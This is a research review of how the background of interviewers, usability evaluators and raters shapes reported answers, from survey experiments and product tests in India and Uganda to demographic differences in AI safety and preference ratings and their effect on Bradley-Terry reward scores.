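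Still, a woman may exaggerate her general knowledge to a visitor from the capital and also hide her contraception from a neighbour. The questions about invented people only test for the exaggeration. Even women who claimed to know neither invented person reported less contraception to local interviewers than to outsiders, so a general readiness to make false claims doesn't explain the whole gap. There were also only six outsiders, and they had more professional experience than the local interviewers. The researchers also checked some other answers from the town against official documents. An early analysis found no support for the rule that interviewers should be strangers.

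The newest experiment leaves the same question open. In *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, Baseler, Chen and Ginn (2026) randomly assigned small-business owners in Kampala, Uganda, either the interviewer from an earlier round or a new one, and completed 836 interviews. Owners with a familiar interviewer gave fewer socially desirable answers on sensitive subjects such as refugees and domestic violence. The difference was 0.15 standard deviations, with only moderate evidence after correcting for testing several outcomes (p = 0.09). There were few differences in answers to factual questions about the business.

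Baseler and colleagues think the owners answered familiar interviewers more honestly. Nobody can observe the owners' true beliefs, so the researchers acknowledge that they are assuming people misreport only in the direction of prevailing norms. If that is true, fewer socially approved answers mean more honest ones. The assumption seems reasonable for opinions about refugees, since the Ugandan government and most people in the sample supported hosting them. It would be a poor assumption wherever the norms of a respondent's own group differ from the country's, which is when people most often recommend matching.

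### Different answers or different people?

The differences above may have arisen because the interviewer affected who agreed to talk rather than what people said, as in the 2008 election polls that Kim and colleagues analysed. Among people who spoke to a Black interviewer, 43.9% said they would vote for Obama, compared with 42.0% of those who spoke to a white one. Black people made up 8.2% of the respondents who spoke to Black interviewers and 6.7% of those who spoke to white ones.

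Part of the raw gap came from differences between polling organisations. Black interviewers conducted 9.7% of Gallup's interviews, largely because Gallup called from Omaha, and 37.4% of those for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. Gallup also found less support for Obama. Accounting for the polling organisation reduced the gap to about one percentage point, and Kim and colleagues attributed 78% of that to the race of the people recruited. The rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

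The gap was also larger early in the campaign. Kim and colleagues trace the change partly to the respondents. Black interviewers recruited extra Black respondents at the same rate throughout, but race predicted support for Obama slightly more strongly in the early months. The larger early gap is therefore not clear evidence that interviewers swayed undecided people.

They had no information on people who refused, and they relied on what respondents told the interviewer about their own race. If some people described their race differently to a Black interviewer, the analysis would have counted that as a difference in recruitment.

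A little arithmetic shows how far this explanation can stretch. If two sets of interviewers recruit different shares of some group, the resulting gap in answers is

(difference in the group's share) × (difference between the group's answers and everyone else's)

The Black share of respondents differed by 1.5 points, which would have produced a gap of only 1.5 points even if every Black voter had backed Obama and nobody else had. A difference in recruitment of this size can explain a small gap in a poll, but not one of 30 or 40 points. It could explain a larger gap if the interviewers' respondents also differed in other ways, such as age or trust in strangers.

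If Black interviewers only recruit more Black respondents, and everyone answers truthfully, pollsters can correct the result by weighting each group to its share of the population. But if respondents change their answers because of the interviewer's race, weighting can't repair those answers. It may even make the result less accurate, because giving more weight to Black respondents also gives more weight to the Black interviewers who questioned a disproportionate number of them.

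Gengler and colleagues examined both effects in one experiment in Qatar. Foreign interviewers conduct most surveys of Qatari citizens, because few citizens want the job. In 2014 the researchers randomly assigned citizens to receive a call from a Qatari or from another Arab, whose accent would reveal that she was foreign. Of the 1,587 people who began the interview, 832 had a Qatari interviewer and 755 a foreign one. The Qatari interviewers' advantage was small and barely distinguishable from chance. They also recruited people with less education, who may have felt more distant from foreigners or found their accents harder to follow.

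The interviewer affected what people said, too. After adjustment for age, gender and education, people left about one question unanswered with a Qatari interviewer and about two with a foreign one. On eight of eleven questions about foreigners and immigration, they expressed less favourable views to a fellow Qatari. For two of those eight, the effect appeared only after the researchers adjusted for differences in who took part. Answers to sensitive political questions that did not involve foreigners hardly differed.

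Gengler and colleagues read the milder answers as politeness towards foreign interviewers. That is plausible, but a Qatari might also exaggerate her hostility to foreigners when she talks to another Qatari. This possibility is harder to dismiss because people described their own finances 3% to 6% more favourably to Qatari interviewers, while their ratings of the national economy did not change. They may have been keeping up appearances in front of a compatriot, or hiding wealth from a foreigner. Without bank statements, it is impossible to tell which, and the fact that people answer more questions does not necessarily mean their answers are more accurate.

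### What would show that the extra reports are correct?

The same doubt applies when a company hires local testers and receives more reports of failures. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 50 wrong answers about medicines during a test. A team working for a foreign evaluator reports 20 answers as wrong, and all 20 are. A team working for a local evaluator reports 45, of which 30 are wrong. The second team has found more of the real failures (60% against 40%), but a third of its reports are false alarms. The company could not learn either of these facts by counting reports.

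Anyone who claims a gain from matching should name the independent standard that shows the extra reports are correct. For the medicines, a pharmacist could check every answer, including those neither team reported, without knowing which team had flagged which answers. For voting, the standard was the official record. Asking about invented celebrities, repeating interviews and looking for contradictory answers are weaker substitutes, because they can show that a respondent is unreliable without showing which of her other answers to believe. Some reports, such as a complaint that an answer demeans an ethnic group, may have no outside record to check against.

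## Do people criticise a product less in front of a foreign researcher?

Before releasing software, designers often watch a few people use it and ask them what went wrong. These usability tests resemble red teaming more closely than opinion surveys do, because their purpose is to find faults. Unlike most survey questions, they also let researchers check how candid people are, by planting some faults that a candid respondent should report.

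Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones, in *Culture and International Usability Testing*, tested this at Virginia Tech, an American university. They copied the website of the local chapter of the Association for India's Development, a charity that supports projects such as health care and literacy in India. They then worsened the copy by making the menus inconsistent from page to page and changing the order of the links. They also made the home page saffron, a religiously sensitive colour that appears in the Indian flag, and the page for new members black, which is inauspicious in Indian culture.

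Sixteen Indian graduate students tested the copy. Each carried out five tasks, such as joining the charity and finding the time of its next community service hour, and then answered a fixed list of questions. Eight had an Indian interviewer and the other eight had an Anglo-American one. Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones chose the students from a pool of 25 so that both groups had adopted American culture to a similarly low degree. Four other graduate students then read the transcripts and counted the problems, suggestions and comments.

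The groups differed on all six measures.

| Measure | Higher with | F(1,7) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability problems named | Indian interviewer | 36.75 | < 0.001 |
| Negative comments | Indian interviewer | 22.90 | < 0.003 |
| Rating of the site, from 1 to 5 | American interviewer | 13.23 | < 0.01 |
| Positive comments | American interviewer | 8.75 | < 0.03 |
| Suggestions | Indian interviewer | 7.91 | < 0.03 |
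| Remarks about Indian culture | Indian interviewer | 5.64 | < 0.05 |

F compares the difference between the groups with the variation left over among individuals, and a larger F is harder to attribute to chance.

The content of the remarks also differed. When the Indian interviewer asked about the colours, one student recognised saffron from the flag, and another wondered whether the designers had meant the flag or Virginia Tech's colours. The American got vaguer answers, such as "Colors are good" and "Orange color's purpose is not evident". The charity's logo includes a drawing of Mahatma Gandhi. Two students praised it to the Indian interviewer, and nobody mentioned it to the American.

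Shared knowledge explains these examples better than politeness does, because telling an American that saffron is in the Indian flag is unlikely to offend. Shi and Clemmensen, in *Relationship Model in Cultural Usability Testing*, likewise suggest that the students said little about such things to the American because they thought the American wouldn't understand. But the American could understand a low rating without knowing anything about India, so politeness probably played a part as well.

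### How much can sixteen interviews show?

The 7 in F(1,7) means that Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones analysed the data as eight pairs, each matching a student in one group with a student in the other. Yet they describe the groups as independent. If the pairing was arbitrary, a different order would have given different values of F. That is unlikely to matter for the number of problems, where the difference is very large, but the result for cultural remarks is only just above 5.59, the usual threshold for significance here. The six results also overlap, since the coders counted every negative comment about the design as a usability problem.

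The bigger weakness is that the study had only one interviewer from each culture, and the Indian one may simply have been better at getting students to talk. The two also behaved differently. The Indian interviewer made small talk about each student's home state and about Indian cultural events in town, which could have put the students at ease and also reminded them of India just before they saw the site. A friendly American who asked about their home states might have narrowed the gap. Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones wanted a third group with an American interviewer who knew India well, but they couldn't find one among the university's graduate students.

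Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones suspect that hierarchy strongly influenced the results. India scores high on power distance, the psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of how far people accept unequal power, and the United States scores low. Deference may therefore have led the students to tone down their criticism. The researchers measured each student's own attitude to power, but they used the scores to check that the groups were alike. They didn't test whether the students with the most respect for hierarchy held back most.

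The students may also have been protecting their own community. An Indian student organisation had made the site, so a student who criticised it to an American was criticising fellow Indians in front of an outsider. In the African surveys that Adida and colleagues analysed, people described their own ethnic group more favourably to outsiders. An Indian who tests an American chatbot has no such reason to defend it, so the result may not apply to foreign products.

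The site had planted faults, so a student who found little wrong with it had either missed them or kept quiet. But Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones report results for all the problems students named, without separating out the planted ones, so the longer lists may have included false alarms. Saffron was also a doubtful fault, since one of the students with the Indian interviewer thought the flag colours were good.

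### "This phone uses my new player"

People in a study may also want to help the investigator. In 1959 the psychologist Martin Orne introduced the term demand characteristics for the cues from which participants infer what the investigator hopes to find. The cues can come from the investigator in person, the instructions, the procedure or gossip about the study. Participants often hope that the study will succeed, so they try to provide the "right" results. Some resent the investigator and try to prove her wrong.

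This differs from social desirability, because someone who praises a researcher's gadget may only want the research to go well. In that case, matching the researcher's background to the participant's may not help, since a researcher from the participant's own country may also be promoting a gadget.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (human-computer interaction), measured the effect of such cues on product tests. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, of whom 250 drove auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis) and 200 were students at the Indian Institute of Science. The two interviewers were female graduate students. One was a white foreigner who had been in the city for about a month, and the other was an Indian who had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke the local language, Kannada.

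In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. She said she was trying to improve video players and pointed to one phone as having her new player. Then she asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same, which was the correct answer. Each row below shows the answers of 50 men.

| Respondents | Interviewer | Preferred her clip | Preferred the other clip | Saw no difference |
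|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Foreign | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Overall, 103 men preferred the interviewer's clip and 41 preferred the other, so 72% of those who chose a clip chose the interviewer's. A rater who compares two chatbot answers does much the same task, although she usually doesn't know which answer the developer favours. Juzek and Ward found a much weaker preference, 52.4%, for words typical of AI.

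The foreign interviewer seems to have influenced the drivers more than the local one did. Five times as many drivers preferred the foreigner's clip as preferred the other one, compared with about twice as many for the local interviewer's. Dell and colleagues found that this gap wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but their test left out the 22 drivers (44%) with the local interviewer and the 8 (16%) with the foreigner who saw no difference between the clips. A chi-squared test on all 100 drivers gives a p of about 0.003. A test chosen after seeing the data calls for a little caution, but it seems wrong to leave those drivers out, because "no difference" was the correct answer.

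Differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain the result, because the local interviewer hailed every rickshaw herself and the foreigner stepped forward only after the driver had agreed to take part.

### A clip that was plainly worse

For the second experiment, Dell and colleagues cut one clip's resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 pixels and halved its frame rate. The interviewer then claimed the worse clip as hers. For comparison, other men saw both clips without anyone claiming either. Dell and colleagues didn't test students with the local interviewer, because the choice of interviewer had made no significant difference to students in the first experiment. Each row again shows 50 men.

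| Respondents | Who claimed the bad clip | Preferred the bad clip | Preferred the good clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

This time the difference between the two interviewers was barely significant (p = 0.049). A foreign researcher working alone might have concluded that drivers preferred the blurry clip, while a local one would have leaned towards the opposite conclusion. The foreign interviewer's result, 27 for the blurry clip against 19, could easily be chance, but she still missed a fault that most drivers saw when nobody had a stake in the answer.

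Whether an interviewer claimed the bad clip affected drivers' preferences more than whether that interviewer was foreign or local. When the foreign interviewer claimed it, 27 drivers preferred it, compared with 18 when the local interviewer claimed it and 4 when nobody did. In this experiment, a company would have done better to hide which product was its own than to hire local interviewers. Dell and colleagues advise researchers to distance themselves from any design they are testing and to ask for facts rather than opinions where they can. They also cite work by Chavan, who sets usability tests within a dramatic story to encourage participants to criticise.

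It isn't clear whether the men believed what they said. After watching two identical clips, one student told the interviewer that her player had a better frame rate, which reduced the blur. Others gave equally detailed reasons. Dell and colleagues infer that the participants seemed to believe the interviewer's player was better, in which case her claim changed their judgement as well as their report. That may be right, but the interviewer had asked each man to explain his choice, so even someone who picked her clip out of politeness would have needed a reason. One participant asked her not to be cross if his honest opinion "wasn't the right one". A secret vote, or letting the men choose a player to keep, might have shown whether they believed their answers.

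### Was it culture or status?

The students' responses are the best evidence that a difference in nationality is not enough to make people favour a foreigner's clip. When the clips were identical, the foreigner's got only 2 percentage points more support than the local's among the students, although she was as foreign to them as to the drivers. Among the drivers, her clip got 32 points more. Chance alone would produce so wide a gap between the two groups only about 3% of the time.

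Dell and colleagues chose students at an elite institute because their social status was close to the interviewers'. The drivers earned $5 to $10 a day. White people usually have high status in India, partly because of its colonial history, so the status gap was widest between the drivers and the foreign interviewer.

But deference to higher-status people doesn't explain all the results. The local interviewer, an English-speaking graduate student, also had higher status than the drivers, so deference should have made them favour her clip more than the students did. With identical clips, she led by ten votes in both groups (19 to 9 and 24 to 14). Something specific to the foreigner's visits must have made the difference.

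The translator may have influenced the drivers' answers. Most drivers spoke little English, so the local interviewer translated for the foreign one, who needed no translator with the students. The drivers therefore faced two people instead of one, and having a translator may have made the foreigner look more important. Dell and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of status from that of the translator. They used a translator because foreign researchers often do, which makes the experiment realistic but harder to interpret. As at Virginia Tech, there was only one foreign interviewer and one local one.

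Yeo's studies in Malaysia also suggest that rank matters. According to Shi and Clemmensen, Yeo found that people who ranked above the person running the test made more negative comments about the product than people who ranked below. In a later study, Yeo found that how well people did with a piece of software often didn't match what they said about it afterwards. People who were new to computers, or who didn't know the evaluator, did badly but still praised the software in the interview. Yeo's explanation was that they were reluctant to criticise and wanted to save the designer's face. People who knew the evaluator worried less about saving face.

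Researchers can usefully compare praise with performance without needing an outside record. If a woman spends ten minutes failing to find a button and then calls the program easy, they can give more weight to the failed search than to her rating. With a chatbot, they could test whether users who rate an answer as clear can then act on it. This comparison can't show why someone gave a kind answer, though. Users may be polite, but beginners may also blame themselves for their difficulties and think the software is fine.

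Dell and colleagues don't expect the same pattern everywhere. Westerners often get special treatment in India, but in rural Kenya, Weinreb found that people distrusted interviewers they didn't know, and some admitted lying to them. There, a foreign researcher might get guarded answers instead of flattering ones.

### What users say aloud and what evaluators hear

Many usability tests use the think-aloud method, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. In the classic version, the evaluator mostly just reminds them to keep talking, while in a more conversational version she also responds and asks questions. If a foreign evaluator makes people less forthcoming, the effect should be larger in the conversational version, where she is harder to ignore.

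In *Usability in a cultural context*, Clemmensen, Yammiyavar and colleagues report on a four-year project in Denmark, India and China. Evaluators with a background similar to the user's more often found the most severe problem in the software. In the interview-like parts of the test, local evaluators got more explanations out of users. When evaluators only watched, the tests went much the same with local and foreign evaluators.

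A longer list of problems doesn't always mean that users said more, however. The interviewer in Bangalore only had to write down an answer, but in a think-aloud test the evaluator usually decides what counts as a problem. Shi and Clemmensen cite research by Hertzum and Jacobsen in which no two evaluators of the same product found the same set of problems. *What Do Usability Evaluators Do in Practice?* (2006) examined recordings of 14 sessions and found that evaluators seemed to look for confirmation of problems they already knew about. A local evaluator may therefore find more problems because users tell her more, or because she understands more of what they tell her. These explanations call for different remedies, since a local colleague can review the recording for hints that a foreign evaluator missed, but it won't contain complaints that users never made.

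Test procedures also vary between countries. *Cultural Usability Tests* (Clemmensen, Shi and colleagues, 2007) studied think-aloud testing at seven companies in the same three countries, as part of the same project. The project's field studies found differences, for example, in how formal the interviews were and in whether evaluators asked questions after each task or only at the end. A foreign evaluator may therefore get different results partly because she runs the test differently.

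The project's experiments on matching were small. In *Cross cultural usability testing*, Clemmensen and Goyal (2005) paired eight people from Denmark and India to test a collection of clip art in Denmark. They found the most problems when evaluator and user were both local. With so few people, one talkative pair could have produced that result.

In a similar pilot in China, described in *Language Issues in Cross Cultural Usability Testing*, Sun and Shi (2007) asked Chinese users to make a wedding invitation from images that contained deliberate mistakes, including a Korean flag and a Japanese flower. Two of the seven evaluator-user pairs had a European evaluator, and the users in those pairs explained their choices more than the others did. Sun and Shi suggest that a test between two people from the same culture can go quickly and smoothly but still miss cultural faults, because the user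 doesn't need to explain anything.

Many of the users had noticed the wrong symbols but said nothing until the evaluator asked. They explained afterwards that their task was to find a suitable picture, so they saw no need to point out the unsuitable ones. Most of them had a Chinese evaluator, so a cultural mismatch can't have been the main reason for their silence. A red teamer told to look for dangerous answers might likewise notice an insulting one and not report it.

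This seems to contradict the Virginia Tech experiment, where students talked about saffron and Gandhi to the interviewer who already knew about them. The difference may lie in the questions. Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones had their interviewers ask directly about the colours, whereas the Chinese users had to bring up the wrong symbols themselves. Perhaps people answer a cultural question more fully when they share a background with the interviewer, but are less likely to mention something they both find obvious. Nobody has tested this properly, and the Chinese pilot had only seven pairs. Clemmensen and colleagues also saw users in India and Denmark explain obvious things to foreign evaluators, but concluded that these tests had missed relevant problems, so evaluators who hear more explanation don't necessarily find more faults.

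Theories of culture have been little help in predicting how people respond to a foreign evaluator. Shi and Clemmensen expected Danes to take little notice of one, because northern Europeans supposedly concentrate on the task, and expected Indians and Chinese to pay more attention to the relationship. The project team applied Hofstede's theory and the psychologist Richard Nisbett's to the same data and concluded that neither could predict how Indian users would behave. The Bangalore drivers reacted strongly to the foreigner even when the product was a video player, which has almost no local content. Shi and Clemmensen had thought the evaluator's background might matter less for such products. However, the clips were of a popular local song and the foreigner had claimed one of the players as her own, which may have affected the drivers' reactions.

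### Newer evidence

Neither the Virginia Tech experiment nor the one in Bangalore seems to have been directly replicated with several interviewers from each background. *Cultural and Linguistic Variables in Usability Testing* (Ouellet, Kang and Girouard, 2021) still found little research on how culture affects usability tests. In that study, 53 international students in Canada tried the website of the country's immigration department, and Indian students criticised it less than Chinese or Nigerian students did. Power distance is a poor explanation for this difference, because the three countries have nearly the same score (77 for India and Nigeria, 80 for China).

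The same white French-Canadian woman ran every session, so the study can't show whether the Indian students liked the site more or were more reluctant to criticise it in front of her. The students also had reason to be careful with any researcher, because the site belonged to the department that handles their visas and work permits, and that department had emailed invitations to the study.

*Intra- and Inter-Cultural Usability in Computer-Supported Collaboration* describes an experiment in which pairs of American and Chinese participants worked together on a computer. The matching was between the two users, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of an evaluator. But it does show that the form of the question can change which group seems more satisfied. The Chinese participants gave parts of the system lower ratings than the Americans did, yet they made more positive comments than negative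 ones, while the Americans were more negative in their comments.

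## Do raters from different backgrounds prefer different AI answers?

Even when a company asks every rater the same question in the same way, the results can depend on which raters it chooses. Researchers know more about this composition effect in AI feedback than about the reporting effect, partly because it is easier to study. They only need to record who the raters are and compare the groups.

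### Who the raters have been

Early feedback datasets contained little information about how preferences differ by rater background. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier samples as small or biased, with raters from narrow crowdwork or technology communities. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) calls most feedback datasets geographically homogeneous, citing three 2022 papers as examples, two by Anthropic and one by DeepMind.

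Saakyan and colleagues also looked for safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics (such as age and gender) and where they came from, and found only 8 among 1,062 candidates. In one of the eight, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account, listing the age, gender, ethnicity and education of the contractors who rated a set of chatbot conversations for Google, but it omits their hourly pay for privacy reasons.

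These are research datasets, and the people whose feedback trains commercial models may be quite different. Casilli found that most online data workers live in low-wage countries, so a pool of raters with similar backgrounds isn't necessarily American. Outsiders can't tell whose preferences a chatbot has learned unless its developer publishes a breakdown of raters by country and language.

### Do people agree on what is harmful?

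*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) asked people to judge conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the larger part, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters per conversation. In the smaller part, 123 raters of various ages and ethnicities in the United States all judged the same 350 conversations. Raters answered up to 24 questions on topics such as bias and misinformation, and a rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

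Homan and colleagues, who analysed the ratings, give the example of a user who suggests looking for "the lynching tree". The chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Among the American raters, 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. American history gives Black raters an obvious reason to see more harm here. But the percentages come from only 23 Black and 25 white raters, and Homan and colleagues picked the example from a large set. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about 2% of conversations, or seven out of 350. The STAR study of red teaming tests whether in-group raters see more harm in general.

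Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference between the main ethnic groups once they held other characteristics constant. But some combinations of characteristics did matter. East Asian women, for instance, were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe.

The difference between countries is easier to see. Saakyan and colleagues estimated, for each of the 990 conversations, whether a majority of each cultural group would call it unsafe. The groups come from the World Values Survey, which places countries on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from concern with survival to self-expression. DICES has raters only in India and the United States, so each group here is one country. In 107 conversations, probably only the Indian group would have found the reply unsafe, and in 23 only the American group would have.

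The Indian raters may be more sensitive to harm, or they may have been more inclined to answer "yes" when an American company asked about it. DICES can't separate these explanations because Google commissioned all the ratings.

Expertise also made a large difference. Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of the American raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority didn't.

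*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered many more countries, but its raters judged social media comments rather than AI answers. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from every region rated each comment. The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned groups such as Muslims or transgender people. For example, most raters in four regions found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, while most raters in the other four did not.

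Yet people in the same region didn't agree with each other much either. Davani and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Sub-Saharan Africa, which stood out most from the other regions, agreement was 0.14 among raters from the region and 0.10 between them and raters from other regions. In the region that includes China, both figures were 0.09. Agreement was low partly because Davani and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that had divided earlier raters. But *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which compares answers written for children, also reports that agreement varied among raters from the same country, although it had only three raters in each of four countries.

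In D3CODE, raters could say that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. This gap looks more like a difference in reporting than in comprehension, since Americans are unlikely to have more trouble than others with English comments about American politics. Perhaps raters elsewhere were more reluctant to admit confusion to the people paying them, and guessed instead. If so, some of the regional differences in offensiveness ratings come from guesses.

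Saakyan and colleagues also applied their method to several other datasets. In most of them, roughly 10% of items would probably be called unsafe by a single cultural group and safe by the others. One item was a comment that the Roman Catholic Church should "wise up". None of the 8 raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all 5 from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

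The 10% figure is rough and could easily be too high. Saakyan and colleagues accepted groups with as few as three votes on an item, so two "unsafe" votes out of three could be enough to count a whole group as objecting. On most graded scales, they also counted anything short of completely safe as unsafe. When they required stronger evidence, the share fell to about 3%. Some of the datasets also contain deliberately provocative material, so neither figure applies to the everyday questions people ask a chatbot.

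### Do people prefer different chatbots?

Choosing the better of two recipes is a different kind of judgement from spotting hate speech, and the evidence on general preferences comes from other datasets. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for one of these, PRISM. Participants wrote their own opening messages, received replies from up to four of 21 models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They could talk about anything in some conversations, but in others Kirk and colleagues asked them to bring up their values or a subject that was controversial where they lived.

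The models' ranking changed with the participants' region. Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a Llama model of similar size ranked seven places lower in Asia. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places in the United States. But Kirk and colleagues found that the top-ranked models also differed considerably between random samples of 100 people, so chance probably explains part of these shifts.

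The topics also differed, with American participants asking about abortion more than people in any other region and older people asking more about elections and travel. A model that handles abortion badly could therefore rank lower in the United States even if people everywhere would judge the same reply alike. To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues looked at near-identical questions from different people. Fourteen participants, half of them religious, had asked whether God exists. People asking the same question still preferred different replies, but groups this small can't show whether the differences follow religion or region.

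*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a much larger project that compared 28 models. The project recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant sent every message to two unnamed models at once, then chose the better model or declared a tie.

Age made the biggest difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. Newer versions have since replaced these models, but a developer whose raters are mostly young would risk misjudging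 how older people rate any model.

Differences in rank can exaggerate differences in preference, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, and a tiny change in votes can move such a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so younger people may have preferred a model because it was better at the topics they asked about. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplies research participants and so has an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

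HUMAINE also suggests why harm ratings and general preferences need to be treated separately. Petrova and colleagues found that only 10% of answers were ties when people were asked which model was better overall, compared with 65% when they were asked about trust, ethics and safety. Ordinary conversations rarely give people much basis for judging safety, so a developer could collect thousands of everyday comparisons without learning where cultures disagree about harm.

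HUMAINE covers only two rich English-speaking countries. Comparisons across many countries are rarer, though the Community Alignment study is one. *Lessons Without Borders? (2026)* asked people in several language regions to read summaries of stories in their own language and choose between two morals for each. In every condition, they preferred AI-written morals to human-written ones. Raters from different places can evidently share a strong preference, at least for the style of a one-line moral.

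### How much does background explain?

Even when group averages differ, they are a poor guide to individual members. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual traits from group averages the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing a rater's group helps to predict her ratings. They took 111,780 ratings that 5,002 Americans gave to toxic comments and trained a model with a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The predictions didn't improve significantly, and randomly shuffled groups worked about as well as the real ones.

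This result is weaker evidence against group differences than it may seem, because the model had already learned from each person's own ratings, which reflect any effect of that person's background. For example, if older people are stricter raters, a model can learn that a particular 60-year-old is strict without knowing their age.

A later experiment avoids this objection. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how people rate texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. For raters who appeared in the training data, telling the model who the rater was improved its predictions far more than giving it the rater's age, gender, race and education. For new raters, those four facts added almost nothing to what the model could predict from the text alone. Demographics had seemed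 to help with raters in the training data mainly because an unusual combination of them could identify a person.

But groups can differ a good deal and still produce this result. Suppose 45% of one group and 25% of another prefer answer A to answer B. The best guess for anyone in either group is B, so knowing someone's group doesn't change the guess, even though the groups are 20 points apart. The experiment shows that demographics are a poor guide for developers who want to personalise answers to individuals, but a gap like this still matters to developers who want to know what a population prefers.

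Some apparent group differences disappear under better statistics. The 36,400 usable ratings in the smaller part of DICES came from only 104 people, and an analysis that treats those ratings as independent can make a whole group look strict because of a few strict members. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias (2025)* reports that gender had no significant effect on how people labelled tweets once the analysis allowed for variation among tweets and among raters.

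Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of harmful language with such methods. In two of them, no rater characteristic mattered by itself. In D3CODE, ratings varied with how much raters cared about protecting others from harm, and with some combinations of country and age or social status. In one dataset, hateful words affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters', so groups may differ on some texts but not others. The method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, which guards against false discoveries but may hide modest real differences.

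Saakyan and colleagues also allowed for differences between individual raters and items, and did find an effect of culture. In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's cultural zone slightly improved the predictions even after they had accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. By itself, cultural zone explained about 5% of the variance between raters on average, as did demographics. Culture's share was only 1.4% for PRISM but 18.4% for a dataset about stereotypes in AI images.

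A difference between groups that accounts for 5% of the variance in raters' strictness could easily change the result of a close vote, although most of the disagreement is still within the groups. For example, if two groups are the same size and strictness follows a bell curve, about 59% of one group and 41% of the other are stricter than the average rater.

The differences are probably not due to one group rating more carelessly than another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics and psychological traits did not predict how inconsistent a rater was in PRISM or in another dataset.

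### One score for everybody

The usual formula for turning raters' choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the two answers' scores. It does not account for differences between groups of raters. Liu and colleagues explain that the developer fits the model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If there are only two answers to one prompt, the best fit predicts that A will be preferred with a probability equal to the share of raters who chose A.

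The model assumes that all raters share the same underlying scores and differ only by chance. If 52% choose A, the model gives the same scores whether everyone is almost indifferent or two groups hold strong and opposite preferences.

Suppose people in group X prefer answer A 60% of the time, and people in group Y prefer it 20% of the time. If 80% of the raters are from group X and the rest are from group Y, A gets 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% of the votes, so the reward model scores A slightly higher. But if the chatbot's users are split evenly between the groups, they would choose A only 40% of the time. The table shows the results for other rater pools.

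| Share of group X in the pool | Votes for A | Score gap d |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

The preferred answer changes from B to A when X's share of the raters passes 75%, even if no rater's preference changes. Training can magnify the error. With the penalty weight τ at 0.1, training on the 80% pool makes A about 2.2 times as likely relative to B as it was before, while training on an evenly split pool would make it about 58 times less likely. Recruiting many more raters in the same proportions would only make the 52% estimate more precise.

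In a similar test with real ratings, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from their American sample, let each group choose its favourite model and then checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 chose worse models more often than groups of 100 did. When only men chose, the sample as a whole tended to be worse off. When 100 white people chose, non-white participants were worse off than when a representative group of 100 did. This didn't show in the average for the whole sample, which was, if anything, slightly higher.

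The most popular model was participants' top choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others, so no single model could have pleased most people.

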